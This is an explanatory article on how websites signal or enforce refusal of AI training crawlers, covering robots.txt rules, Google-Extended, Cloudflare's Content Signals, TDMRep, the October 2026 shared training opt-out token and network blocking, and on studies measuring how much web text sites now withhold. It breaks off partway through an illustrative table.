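# Shrinking open web data: how sites refuse AI crawlers and what it means for training data

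## How do web pages become training data?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text. Much of it comes from the open web, the pages that any person or program can fetch without logging in or paying. AI companies collect these pages with crawlers, programs that automatically fetch web pages and follow the links in them. Site owners tolerated crawlers for decades, largely because the familiar ones worked for search engines, which sent readers to their sites. Since 2023, many owners have stopped tolerating those that collect text for AI. Some ask these crawlers to stay away, some block them, and others have moved their pages behind logins or sold licences.

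The effect of a site's refusal on an AI developer depends on how the site's pages would reach a model and how much text would be lost along the way anyway.

### From page to model

A crawler might find a link to a cycling forum thread in which someone asks how to adjust a hub gear and three people reply. It requests the thread's address, and the forum's server sends the page, just as it would to a person's browser. The crawler may belong to an AI company or to Common Crawl, a non-profit with a free public archive of crawled pages, which many developers use instead of crawling the whole web themselves.

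The entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007 for researchers who could not afford their own crawling infrastructure. Its crawler, CCBot, fetches only part of the web and gives priority to addresses close to the densely linked core, so the hub-gear thread is more likely to be captured if other sites link to the forum. In two weeks of November 2026, CCBot captured 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Only about a third of the addresses were new to the archive.

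Language models have relied heavily on this archive. Common Crawl reports that filtered versions of its data supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, about 0.8 of an English word.) It also cites a Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on such versions. The practice has continued, and the pretraining data described in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) includes Common Crawl archives up to October 2025.

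The crawler downloads each page as code, most of which is not prose. A page with four forum posts also contains menus, scripts and a footer, which an extraction program has to remove. In the November 2026 archive, the compressed raw files take up 87.78 tebibytes and the plain-text versions take up 6.03, about a fifteenth as much.

Cleaning then removes far more. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts the documents left at each stage of processing Common Crawl archives from 2013 to 2024 for Meituan, a Chinese technology company. Deleting exact copies cut the total from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion. The crawler returns to many of the same addresses month after month, so many duplicates are to be expected. A blacklist of spam and adult sites reduced the count to 39.1 billion, and simple rules, such as a minimum number of words, reduced it to 34.2 billion. A small model then scored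 every document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and the team dropped any that fell short on even one of the four. That left 23.2 billion, about one in eight of the original documents. The team then removed near-copies and pages that differ only in a few figures, such as salary calculators repeated state by state, and sampled from the rest, favouring informative documents. The finished corpus, or collection of training text, holds 2 trillion tokens.

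Other developers follow similar steps, often in a different order, and *AICC* (2025) lists nearly all of them as established practice. The thresholds vary more. If Li and colleagues had kept the conventional rules, which reject any text of fifty words or fewer and tend to reject pages full of symbols, 12.7 billion documents would have passed that stage instead of 34.2 billion. A brief exchange about a hub gear is the sort of page the older rules would remove. The supply of training text therefore depends partly on the developer's choices. A developer who loses pages to refusals can make up some of the volume by filtering less strictly, though the replacement pages may be worse.

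If the thread survives, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, and it joins the corpus for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns probabilities to the tokens that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. For example, if a reply in the thread explains that you turn the adjuster until the two yellow lines meet, training makes "lines" slightly more probable after "the two yellow". Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens.

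Developers cannot easily remove a site's data from a model after training. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarises a September 2024 meeting of engineers, publishers and AI companies held by the Internet Architecture Board, which looks after the internet's long-term technical direction. Participants pointed out that every answer uses the whole model, so its operator cannot switch off the part that came from one site. A site's preference therefore has to reach the developer before training to affect that model.

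### Public corpora and their head domains

Leading AI companies rarely publish their training sets, so researchers usually study public corpora instead. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) examines three, all derived from Common Crawl. Google's C4 uses crawl data from April 2019 and covers 15.9 million web domains. RefinedWeb, from the Technology Innovation Institute, uses crawls from 2008 to February 2023 and covers 33.2 million. Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses crawls from May 2020 to June 2023 and covers 45.2 million. About 10.1 million domains appear in all three. Corpora have kept growing, and Dolma 3 Mix, which the Allen Institute introduced in *Olmo 3* (2025), has 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. *AICC* reports that Hugging Face's FineWeb has 15 trillion.

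Tokens are spread very unevenly across those millions of domains. The relatively few sites that supply the most tokens to a corpus are called its head domains. Longpre and colleagues took the top 2,000 from each of the three corpora, which came to about 3,950 sites after removing duplicates. News sites, encyclopedias and social media are prominent among them, while the long tail has more blogs, shops and organisations' websites. A refusal by one head domain can remove more text than refusals by thousands of small sites, so a survey that counts sites can give a very different answer from one that counts tokens.

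### What an automated visitor has come for

Some automated visits to the cycling forum are unrelated to training. A program may be indexing the page for a search engine, or fetching it because someone has just asked a chatbot a question. OpenAI and Anthropic run a separately named program for each purpose.

| Purpose of the visit | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting pages for training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
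| Indexing pages for search | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot |
| Fetching a page at a user's request | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User |

Separate crawlers for training and search allow a site to refuse training and still appear in a chatbot's search results. But if a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for training and search. OpenAI also warns that a site's crawling rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, which visits pages at a user's request, whereas Anthropic lets sites block its equivalent, Claude-User.

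Sites can use the label Google-Extended to keep Google from using their pages to improve its Gemini models. The label has no crawler of its own, and Google fetches pages under its existing crawler names. A crawler that collects pages for several purposes, such as search and AI, is a mixed-use crawler. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear object in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that publishers cannot tell which purpose a visit from Google's crawler serves. The problem is real, though the three have an interest in the matter. They write for Cloudflare, a network company that sits in front of more than a fifth of the web and sells tools for managing crawlers.

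Cloudflare also publishes the best-known counts of crawler traffic. *AI Adoption Trends Q3 2026* (2026) reports that training accounted for 47.6% of AI crawlers' requests between July and September 2026, mixed-use crawlers for 38.9%, search for 8.3% and users' requests for 3.7%. These shares depend on how Cloudflare labels crawlers, so they are less precise than the decimals suggest. When Cloudflare relabelled some of its past data, about eight percentage points of August's traffic moved from search to training, though the crawlers' behaviour had not changed.

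### The robots.txt file

A site states its wishes to all these visitors in robots.txt, a public text file at the top level of its address. The cycling forum's might have five lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/
```

Each "User-agent" line opens a group of rules for the crawler it names. A crawler follows the group that names it, and uses the group marked with an asterisk only if no group does. The first line names GPTBot, and "Disallow: /" covers the whole site because every path begins with a slash. GPTBot is not allowed to fetch anything, not even the free part of the archive, because the later group does not apply to it.

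ClaudeBot has no group of its own, so it uses the asterisk group. It compares the start of each path with the rules and follows the longest match. A page under /archive/2019/ matches only the "Disallow" rule, so ClaudeBot should not fetch it. A page under /archive/free/ matches both rules, but the "Allow" rule is longer, so ClaudeBot may fetch it. The hub-gear thread, under /threads/, matches neither rule, so ClaudeBot may fetch it too. The forum's owner may well have meant to refuse all AI training, but the file excludes only the one training crawler it names.

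*RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, also specifies what a crawler may do when it can't retrieve a site's robots.txt file. If the server reports that the file doesn't exist, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the server fails while responding, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits.

According to *The case for the robots exclusion protocol*, Martijn Koster came up with robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers had overwhelmed his website. Search engines adopted it, and it worked as an informal convention until 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it as a proposed standard. In that document, Koster and colleagues write that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". A crawler that ignores robots.txt, or never reads it, can request the hub-gear thread and the server will send it. To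 stop this, a site needs network-level blocking, in which the server or the delivery network in front of it refuses to send the page. Newer opt-out signals still rely on the crawler's cooperation. They include one that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all agreed to support in October 2026, as Cooper (2026) describes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*.

### Why developers have wanted more text

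AI developers need more text as their computing budgets grow. Pretraining a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between the two. They found that N and D should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives a budget of 0.3 × D², so the number of tokens rises with the square root of the compute, and a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text.

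The 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, which by the formula took roughly 10²⁴ operations. The efficient recipe for that much compute would be a larger model and only about 1.9 trillion tokens, but developers often use far more text than is efficient because a smaller model costs less to run afterwards. With a hundred times the compute, even the efficient recipe needs about 19 trillion tokens, more than all of FineWeb. Estimates of how much usable text exists in total are disputed. At the 2024 workshop that Nottingham and Krishnan describe, one AI vendor said that "there are plenty of tokens available" for training even if many sites opt out.

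### How the supply can shrink

People use the phrase "closing web" for several different losses. When a site refuses AI crawlers, people can still read its pages, but a developer loses them if its crawler obeys the request or is blocked. A paywall or login takes a page off the open web for search engines and archives as well as AI companies, unless the site makes an exception for them.

Under an exclusive licence, the text still goes into the buyer's models, but the buyer's competitors can't use it. The supply of text also falls when people write less in public, a change that sites' crawling rules don't show. If the cyclist takes the hub-gear question to a chatbot or a private chat group, the three replies never appear on the forum, and a developer cannot buy them from the forum's owner.

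## How can a site refuse AI training?

Suppose the owner of the cycling forum wants to keep its threads out of AI training but still wants search engines and chatbots to link to them. As of December 2026, the owner can't tell every company this with a single setting. The owner can state a preference, which developers may ignore, or refuse to send pages to crawlers, which is firmer but less precise. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, describes several of the available signals in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* and finds that in practice they overlap only partly.

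### Rules for named crawlers

In August 2023, OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, and the robots.txt lines that disallow it. Other developers have since named their own crawlers, and the basic way to refuse is still to list each one in robots.txt. A site owner writes a "Disallow" group for GPTBot, another for ClaudeBot and another for CCBot, because the site's text can also reach the same models through Common Crawl's archive.

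Blocking training crawlers by name comes close to what the owner wants with OpenAI and Anthropic, which run separate crawlers for training and search. But the list misses a new company's crawler until the owner hears of the company, and some bots hide their identity, as *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025) notes. The owner could instead allow only Googlebot and Bingbot, but that also turns away archives and small search engines. An earlier critique, *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt outs*, adds that few rights holders understand robots.txt, and that those who do may keep putting the job off.

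The rules also apply only to addresses on the forum's own server. If a member pastes the hub-gear replies into another site, the forum's rules don't cover the copy.

### Google-Extended

The Google-Extended label, which dates from September 2023, doesn't stop Googlebot from visiting. It covers both the training of future Gemini models and grounding, which means fetching current pages to support an answer while the model is writing it. Grounding is used in the Gemini apps and on Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's documentation describes no way to refuse training and keep grounding. The forum's owner therefore has to give up links from Gemini to keep the threads out of Gemini's training.

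Google-Extended has no effect on AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results. Google's snippet controls let publishers limit how much of their text those summaries use, but the controls also restrict the previews in ordinary search results. A publisher that refuses Googlebot has to leave Google Search as well, and Press Gazette reports that people have called this an "unenviable choice". The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened a consultation on these controls in January 2026, as Google acknowledged in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*. In June, Google announced a separate control for its AI search features in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, but this control does not affect training.

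### Signals about use

Crawler rules govern who may fetch a page. Several other signals concern what a company may do with the page afterwards.

The oldest opt-out method with a legal basis is the TDM (text and data mining) Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, which a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium developed. European Union copyright law lets companies mine works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has reserved the right. To reserve it, a site's server sends the line "tdm-reservation: 1" with each page. The owner can also put the reservation in the page's code or in a single file for the whole site, and can link to a policy with licensing terms. EDRLab, a European organisation for digital publishing, stresses that an owner who reserves the right keeps authority over mining and can still allow it. The basic signal covers every kind of mining, so any distinction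 between AI training and, say, market research has to go into the linked policy.

Cloudflare's Content Signals, which the company introduced in September 2025, are more precise. The owner adds a line to robots.txt:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=yes, ai-train=no
```

The three values cover, in order, search indexing, feeding the page to a model as it answers a question, and training. An owner who omits one neither grants nor refuses that use. The cycling forum's owner can use this line to state exactly what they want, but it works only if developers have written software that looks for it. Google's robots.txt parser drops any line it does not recognise, as Sasson notes.

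Image owners can also embed a preference in the file itself, using a label such as the one IPTC maintains, so that it survives copying. The informal "noai" tag, which the art site DeviantArt created in 2022, goes in the page or its headers instead. Plain text has no comparable place for a label, so a forum reply loses its owner's preference when someone pastes it elsewhere.

### The IETF's unfinished vocabulary

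These signals use different mechanisms and lack a common vocabulary, as the title of Paul Keller's review of them at the end of 2025, *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (2026), suggests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the robots.txt standard, set up a working group called AI Preferences nearly two years ago to agree on common terms. IPTC's *The IETF AI Preferences Design Team workshop* describes how owners would use robots.txt rules to control how crawlers collect content, and the new preferences to state how companies may use it.

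The group has adopted two drafts, one defining the uses and one specifying how a site attaches its preferences to its pages. It has spent most of its time on definitions. Search engines use AI at many stages, so refusing "AI" in general could remove a page from ordinary search results. The IETF therefore wants sites to express preferences about purposes, such as training a model or presenting search results, and leave the choice of technology to developers.

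Even "training" proved hard to define. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026) record a debate over whether a model trained only to classify things can also generate them. Some participants feared that a broad definition would cover harmless tools, possibly including spam filters for forums. A few proposed separate definitions for general-purpose and specialised generative models, leaving out simple classifiers.

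By early November 2026, according to Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the group had made progress towards a definition of AI training and had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search. It was still arguing over grounding and other uses that happen while a model answers. Those uses matter to a site owner who objects to AI summaries of their content but doesn't much mind AI training on it.

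### The shared token of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour a shared training opt-out in robots.txt. Kevin Kelley, a technical lead for standards at Anthropic, submitted the opt-out's specification, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, to the IETF on the same day.

Kelley's idea is to reuse the "User-agent" line. Where an owner would normally write the name of a crawler, the owner writes the name of a purpose, which Kelley calls a policy token. No crawler goes by that name. The cycling forum's file might read:

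```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /guides/
```

The asterisk group controls fetching, and the token group controls training. A crawler with no group of its own may fetch the hub-gear thread under /threads/, since the asterisk group blocks only the archive. Its operator should leave the thread out of training, because the thread matches only "Disallow: /" in the token group. The forum's repair guides match both rules in that group, and the longer rule applies, as elsewhere in robots.txt, so the owner has stated a preference in favour of training on the guides.

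A company can respect the token and still request every page on the site. According to *One Signal, Three Decisions* (Phillips, 2026), Kelley's draft allows a company to skip pages it may not use but does not require it to. An owner whose server is strained by the traffic still needs crawler rules or a block.

The asterisk in robots.txt never matches the token, so an owner who has written only "User-agent: *" and "Disallow: /" has asked every crawler to stay away but has stated no preference about AI training. If a company obtained the site's pages by some other route, it would find no opt-out in that file. A file with no token group also states no preference, and when Kelley wrote, no robots.txt file on the web had such a group. The design has some merit, since many people wrote their wildcard rules to manage crawling and were not thinking of AI. But owners who believe they have already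 refused everything will have to opt out of training separately.

The token uses the definition of training from the working group's vocabulary draft. Phillips gives that definition as using a work to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model, so it doesn't cover indexing the thread for search or giving the thread to a chatbot that is composing an answer. A private agreement can also override the signal, so a site that has sold a licence doesn't have to rewrite its file.

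The group's existing draft already contains a mechanism similar to Kelley's, but Cooper expects that many current crawlers could read Kelley's token sooner, which is the proposal's main advantage. According to Kelley's abstract, quoted in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026), the proposal adds "no new directive names and no new grammar".

### What each company has promised

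The four companies have agreed on the wording of the opt-out, but not on when it starts or how much it covers.

| Company | When it will honour the token | What an opt-out will cover | How a site controls grounding or AI search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Training | A separate setting for each page |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training, plus Gemini grounding unless the site has its own Google-Extended rule | Google-Extended, which also governs training |
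| OpenAI | "In the coming months", as of 30 October 2026 | Training | Existing rules for its other crawlers |
| Anthropic | Work has started; no date | Training | Existing rules for its other crawlers |

*What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content* (Owen, 2026) relays a report in The Verge that Anthropic had already adopted the token, but Kelley told the working group only that the company had "already started implementing support".

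Google's reading of the token has the largest side effect. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a post in which John Mueller of Google writes that the company plans to treat a training opt-out as a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the site mentions Google-Extended separately. An owner who adds the token to keep the forum out of training would also lose grounding in Gemini. The owner can restore grounding by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but that also permits Google to train on the forum, and the shared signal has no way to allow one without the other.

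Microsoft separates training from grounding. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a grounding preference that allows use by default. A site owner can refuse grounding or choose a middle value, "DisallowExtended", which lets Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, use the page but withholds it from the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses. Refusing grounding may make a site less visible in AI answers but does not affect its place in ordinary Bing results. Of the four arrangements, this is the best for the cycling forum, which can refuse training with one opt-out in robots.txt and leave grounding on.

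Microsoft is withdrawing its old opt-out method, so sites that use it need to act. Since 2023 the company has treated two page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as limits on AI use, but they will stop counting as AI preferences on 1 March 2027. From 15 December 2026, sites still using the tags can set a temporary grounding preference, which expires on 30 September 2027. Sasson reports from Microsoft's guidance that once the company detects one of the new preferences anywhere on a site, it will disregard the old tags across the whole site. An owner who converts a few pages as a trial could therefore remove the protection from all the others.

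OpenAI says its existing crawler rules will stay in force alongside the token. Sasson found no statement of which will take precedence if an owner allows GPTBot but refuses training through the token, or the reverse. Site owners would be sensible to keep the two consistent and to leave every existing crawler rule in place until the companies have switched the token on.

Meta has made no commitment to the token. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone wrote that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences. Publishers had just been fighting Meta over new commercial terms for websites "associated with" business accounts on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads. After Nieman Lab reported in mid-October that the terms would permit scraping, Meta deleted the word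 "train" and limited the use of scraped content to "advertising and business products". The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 publishers, still asked Meta to withdraw the terms. Meta moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November, as Guaglione (2026) reports in *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback*. Meta maintains that the terms do not change how it crawls and that site owners can go on using robots.txt. The dispute still shows a weakness of any public signal, because a site's owner may have accepted different terms in a contract that few people read closely.

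### Is the token worth having?

Alex Springer, technical lead at the publishers' standards coalition SPUR, objects that the token leaves training permitted unless an owner refuses. This is not strictly correct, because a site without the token has stated no preference, and Kelley does not count that as consent. But the objection is fair in practice. Developers already collect pages whose owners have said nothing, and the EU's exception makes mining lawful if the owner has not reserved rights. The effort therefore falls on people who want to refuse, many of whom will never hear of the token. Requiring permission in advance would shift that effort to developers, but the IETF could not impose such a rule without the backing of a legislature or a court.

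Springer also called four companies' backing of a draft that the working group had not reviewed "the antithesis" of the standards process. Anyone can submit such a draft, and people submit more than a thousand a year. It has no formal standing, and the group may adopt it, fold it into its own work or ignore it. Cooper thinks the draft's official status may hardly matter. If the largest search and AI companies all read the token and site owners start using it, it will be the standard in practice whatever the IETF decides. That prospect supports Springer's complaint about procedure, but it is also the best reason for a site owner to use the token.

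Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, which manages advertising for websites, called the token "window dressing". The companies have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using sources such as Common Crawl. This seems to me the most damaging objection, though it is aimed more at the companies' promises than at the token's design. The token concerns how a page is used, whichever crawler collected it, so a developer could apply it to a purchased or archived collection by checking each page's original address. None of the four companies has promised to do that. If they did, the token would cover pages obtained this way, which a GPTBot rule cannot, but it would still miss copies on other sites.

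Cooper's own complaint is that the four left out search. The working group's vocabulary also defines search, and Google and Microsoft, which handle almost all web searches, could have given owners a simple way to declare "search yes, training no". Phillips adds that owners cannot check whether a company is honouring the signal, a problem that the report on the 2024 workshop had already noted for opt-outs in general.

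The companies argue mainly, and reasonably, that the token is convenient. An owner can refuse several developers in one step, including any that adopt the token later, without tracking the names of their crawlers. Owners who want to treat companies differently can still use the older rules. Google argues that sites will benefit from the IETF's definition of training now, while the debate over other uses continues. It says publishers, civil society groups and regulators had asked for an industry-wide control, and it cites the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to respecting machine-readable preferences. Those companies would break a public commitment if they ignored a clearly stated refusal, so the token carries slightly more weight than an ordinary request. Even Bannister allowed that it gives site owners one more tool.

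### Refusing to send the page

A site owner who doesn't want to rely on crawler operators' cooperation can block crawlers at the network level. The crawler then receives an error code, usually 403 ("forbidden"), instead of the page. *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) recommends this for programs that fetch a page at a chatbot user's request, because most of them ignore robots.txt.

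The simplest blocks rely on the name a visitor gives, so a dishonest crawler can get past them by posing as an ordinary browser. Delivery networks therefore also check network addresses and behaviour, which would be hard for a single forum to do alone. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owner of every new domain whether to allow AI crawlers. That month it also offered to maintain customers' robots.txt files and gave customers the option to block AI bots only on pages with ads.

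A network can recognise a crawler but cannot control what it later does with a page. This is a problem with mixed-use crawlers, which collect pages for both search and AI training. Fox warns that Cloudflare customers who choose "Block" for AI training also stop Googlebot, Bingbot and Apple's Applebot, and so drop out of search. Blocking Googlebot also blocks the search engine Brave, which Claude uses to search the web. In September 2026 Cloudflare added a "Disallow AI Training" setting for owners who want to refuse training but stay in search. Mixed-use crawlers still get the page under this setting, so the refusal again depends on whether Google, Microsoft and Apple honour it.

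Blocks also catch visitors that nobody meant to exclude. Common Crawl reports that participants at a workshop discussed US government websites that had inadvertently blocked the official 2024 End of Term Archive, a project to preserve federal sites between administrations. Common Crawl has an interest here, since the same defences stop its crawler, CCBot, but its complaint about openness is fair. Unlike a robots.txt file, which anyone can read, a network block is visible to outsiders only when they run into it. Site owners sometimes don't know about a block either, and Fox advises those who have lost visibility to check whether their host, their delivery network or another department has set one up. A platform or hosting company that blocks crawlers on an owner's behalf is exercising delegated consent, and its choice may not match the owner's.

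A login blocks people as well as crawlers, so a cyclist who arrives at the hub-gear thread from a search engine also gets a sign-in form. If the forum makes an exception for Googlebot, it has to trust Google with the full text. Some large forums are nonetheless moving towards logins. Owen cites a TechCrunch report of 29 October 2026 that Reddit is shifting to a logged-in experience. Some paywalled sites withhold the article until the reader has paid, while others send the whole text and rely on a script in the browser to hide it. A crawler that doesn't run the script can read the entire article.

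## How much of the web now refuses AI crawlers?

Published estimates range from about 1% to about 40%, mostly because researchers counted different sites. In five European countries, slightly more than 1% of websites refuse AI training. About 10% of the million most visited sites block GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, as do nearly 40% of news publishers. Researchers have less often measured how much text these refusals cover. In January 2025, they covered about 8% of the tokens in one large English corpus.

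### The jump in 2023 and 2024

Longpre and colleagues made the best-known measurement in 2024. They audited about 14,000 domains: roughly 3,950 head domains of C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and 10,000 more drawn at random from the domains common to all three. For each domain, they collected monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024, using the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of saved web pages. The audit therefore shows roughly when each site changed its rules.

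The team graded every robots.txt file, from no restrictions to a ban on the whole site, for the crawlers of seven organisations: five AI developers (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta), Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. All of a domain's tokens count as restricted if it bans at least one of the seven from the entire site. A newspaper that bans only GPTBot therefore counts as fully restricted, even though Anthropic and Google may still crawl it. Partial bans, such as closing only a site's archive, don't count.

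By this measure, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from restricted domains in mid-2023, rising to 5–7% in April 2024. Among the head domains, the share rose from under 3% to 20–33%, depending on the corpus. The rise began directly after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended in 2023.

The figures for whole corpora are estimates, because the team read the files of the head domains but inferred the rest from the random sample. The 95% confidence intervals run from 3.5% at the low end for C4 to 8.9% at the high end for RefinedWeb. The contrast between large and small sites is firmer. Restrictive robots.txt files were present on 38.4% of the 100 largest domains, 26.5% of the 2,000 largest, and 3.4% of the random sample. News sites contributed heavily, with nearly 45% of the news tokens in the head domains coming from sites with a full ban, up from 3% a year earlier.

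In the head domains of C4, sites supplying at least 28% of the tokens banned one or more of the seven organisations, but no single organisation was banned from all of that text. Bans covered 25.9% of the tokens for OpenAI's crawlers, 13.3% each for Anthropic's and Common Crawl's, 9.8% for Google's AI label, 4.9% for Cohere, 4.1% for Meta and 1.0% for Google's ordinary search crawler. A developer that ran its own crawler and obeyed only the rules addressed to it could have lost from 4% to 26% of this text, depending on the developer.

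Sites that refused at least one of the AI organisations refused OpenAI 91.5% of the time, but Cohere and Meta only about 52% each. Longpre and colleagues think part of this gap is oversight, probably because site owners had not heard of some crawlers or had not kept their lists up to date. About 4.5% of sites banned "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic said were not its own, but forgot to ban ClaudeBot.

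The audit ended with a forecast from a statistical model that extends a series by its past trend and seasonal pattern. The model predicted that by April 2025 sites would fully restrict a further 2–4 percentage points of the tokens in each corpus, and a further 7–11 points in the head domains. Added to the 2024 figures, the first increase would bring the total to roughly 7–11% of all tokens. The series goes back to 2016, but most of the rise happened in under a year, so the data provided little basis for predicting how long such a rise would last.

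### Token counts since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated this audit with the same corpora and list of crawlers, so the forecast has not been tested directly, though three later counts come close.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) filtered FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rates as educational. They deleted pages from sites whose robots.txt files, as of January 2025, disallowed the AI crawlers on their list. This removed 8% of the corpus's tokens, which is within the range that Longpre and colleagues had forecast for April 2025. The result only weakly supports the forecast, because the corpus and the list of crawlers differ, and the 2024 estimate for RefinedWeb already had an upper bound of 8.9%.

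*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a language model built in Switzerland, gives almost the same loss for FineWeb-Edu, from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion. This is probably the same measurement, since the two papers share senior authors. *Apertus* also reports that FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus, shrank from 47 trillion tokens to 45 trillion, or about 4%, so English text seems to have lost about twice as large a share. The filter removed every page from any site that blocked even one of the listed crawlers.

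Both papers apply recent refusals to pages that Common Crawl collected years earlier, so they can remove only pages already in the archive. CCBot obeys robots.txt, so if a newspaper has blocked it since 2023, its later articles never entered the archive and are missing from the totals both before and after filtering. The 8% is therefore the share of the archive that sites have since tried to withdraw. The share of newly published text that crawlers are not allowed to collect could well be higher.

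Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found a much larger figure in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. They sampled pages that entered FineWeb-Edu before 2024 and checked whether CCBot could still fetch them in August 2025. Pages it could no longer fetch held more than 20% of the tokens. This is higher than 8% even though it covers one crawler instead of a list. The main reason is probably that the sample included only sites among the million most visited, where refusals are more common. The check also came seven months later, and it tested each page's own address, so it caught sites that had closed only a section.

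These counts all date from 2025. The newer studies count sites rather than tokens, and there appears to be no published estimate of the share of training tokens that sites refuse to AI crawlers as of the end of 2026.

### Shares of sites in 2025 and 2026

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also fetched the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites in September 2025, based on usage data from Google's Chrome browser. Those sites account for 95% of Chrome's page loads, and 10.6% of them banned GPTBot outright. The rate rose with popularity, to 13.4% in the top 100,000 and 25.2% in the top thousand. It also varied by subject, with more than 14% of entertainment sites banning GPTBot compared with only 4.0% of shopping sites. About 4.0% of the million blocked even Googlebot, the crawler for Google Search, so some of the sites that block GPTBot may be blocking crawlers in general.

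Sites across the wider web refuse much less often. In October 2026, Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded in its July to September crawls. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (1.3%) refused AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

Lawenda counted any of several signals as a refusal, including a robots.txt rule that bans a named AI crawler from the whole site, a Content Signals line refusing training, and a plain-language statement. A ban on all crawlers didn't count because it isn't specific to AI, but including such bans would raise the national rates only slightly, to between 1.19% and 4.03%. The study covers five national domain endings, so it leaves out companies in those countries that use a .com address, and its results don't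 represent the United States or Asia.

IPTC checks the robots.txt files of about 500 news publishers to see which of 63 AI and scraping crawlers they block. It found that 50.9% block none and about a quarter block more than twenty, which suggests that many publishers now copy a long blocklist instead of choosing individual companies to refuse. The table compares IPTC's rates with those for the million most visited sites.

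| Crawler or label | Million most visited sites, 2025 | News publishers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 9.5% | 41.3% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 10.6% | 38.1% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 9.1% | 37.5% |
| Google-Extended (Google, Gemini) | 8.9% | 29.9% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity, AI search) | 6.0% | 29.7% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, users' requests) | 6.5% | 24.8% |

In the 2024 audit, sites restricted OpenAI's crawlers from about twice as much of the text as Anthropic's. The two companies' figures are similar in both columns here. The columns and the audit measure different things, but the gap was partly due to oversight and should shrink as site owners adopt ready-made blocklists. News publishers still block Google-Extended less often, and programs that fetch a page at a user's request face fewer bans than training crawlers do.

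The share of news sites that refuse AI crawlers depends on which list of sites a researcher uses. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 34.2% of 3,668 outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check banned GPTBot, compared with just over 14% of sites in Cloudflare's news and politics category, which also includes government and advocacy sites. The share also varies by type of outlet. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites refuse at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

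### How one web gives several percentages

Suppose the whole web consists of ten sites, and only the national newspaper refuses AI crawlers. It bans GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot.

| Site | Popular? | News? | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | Yes | Yes | 15 |
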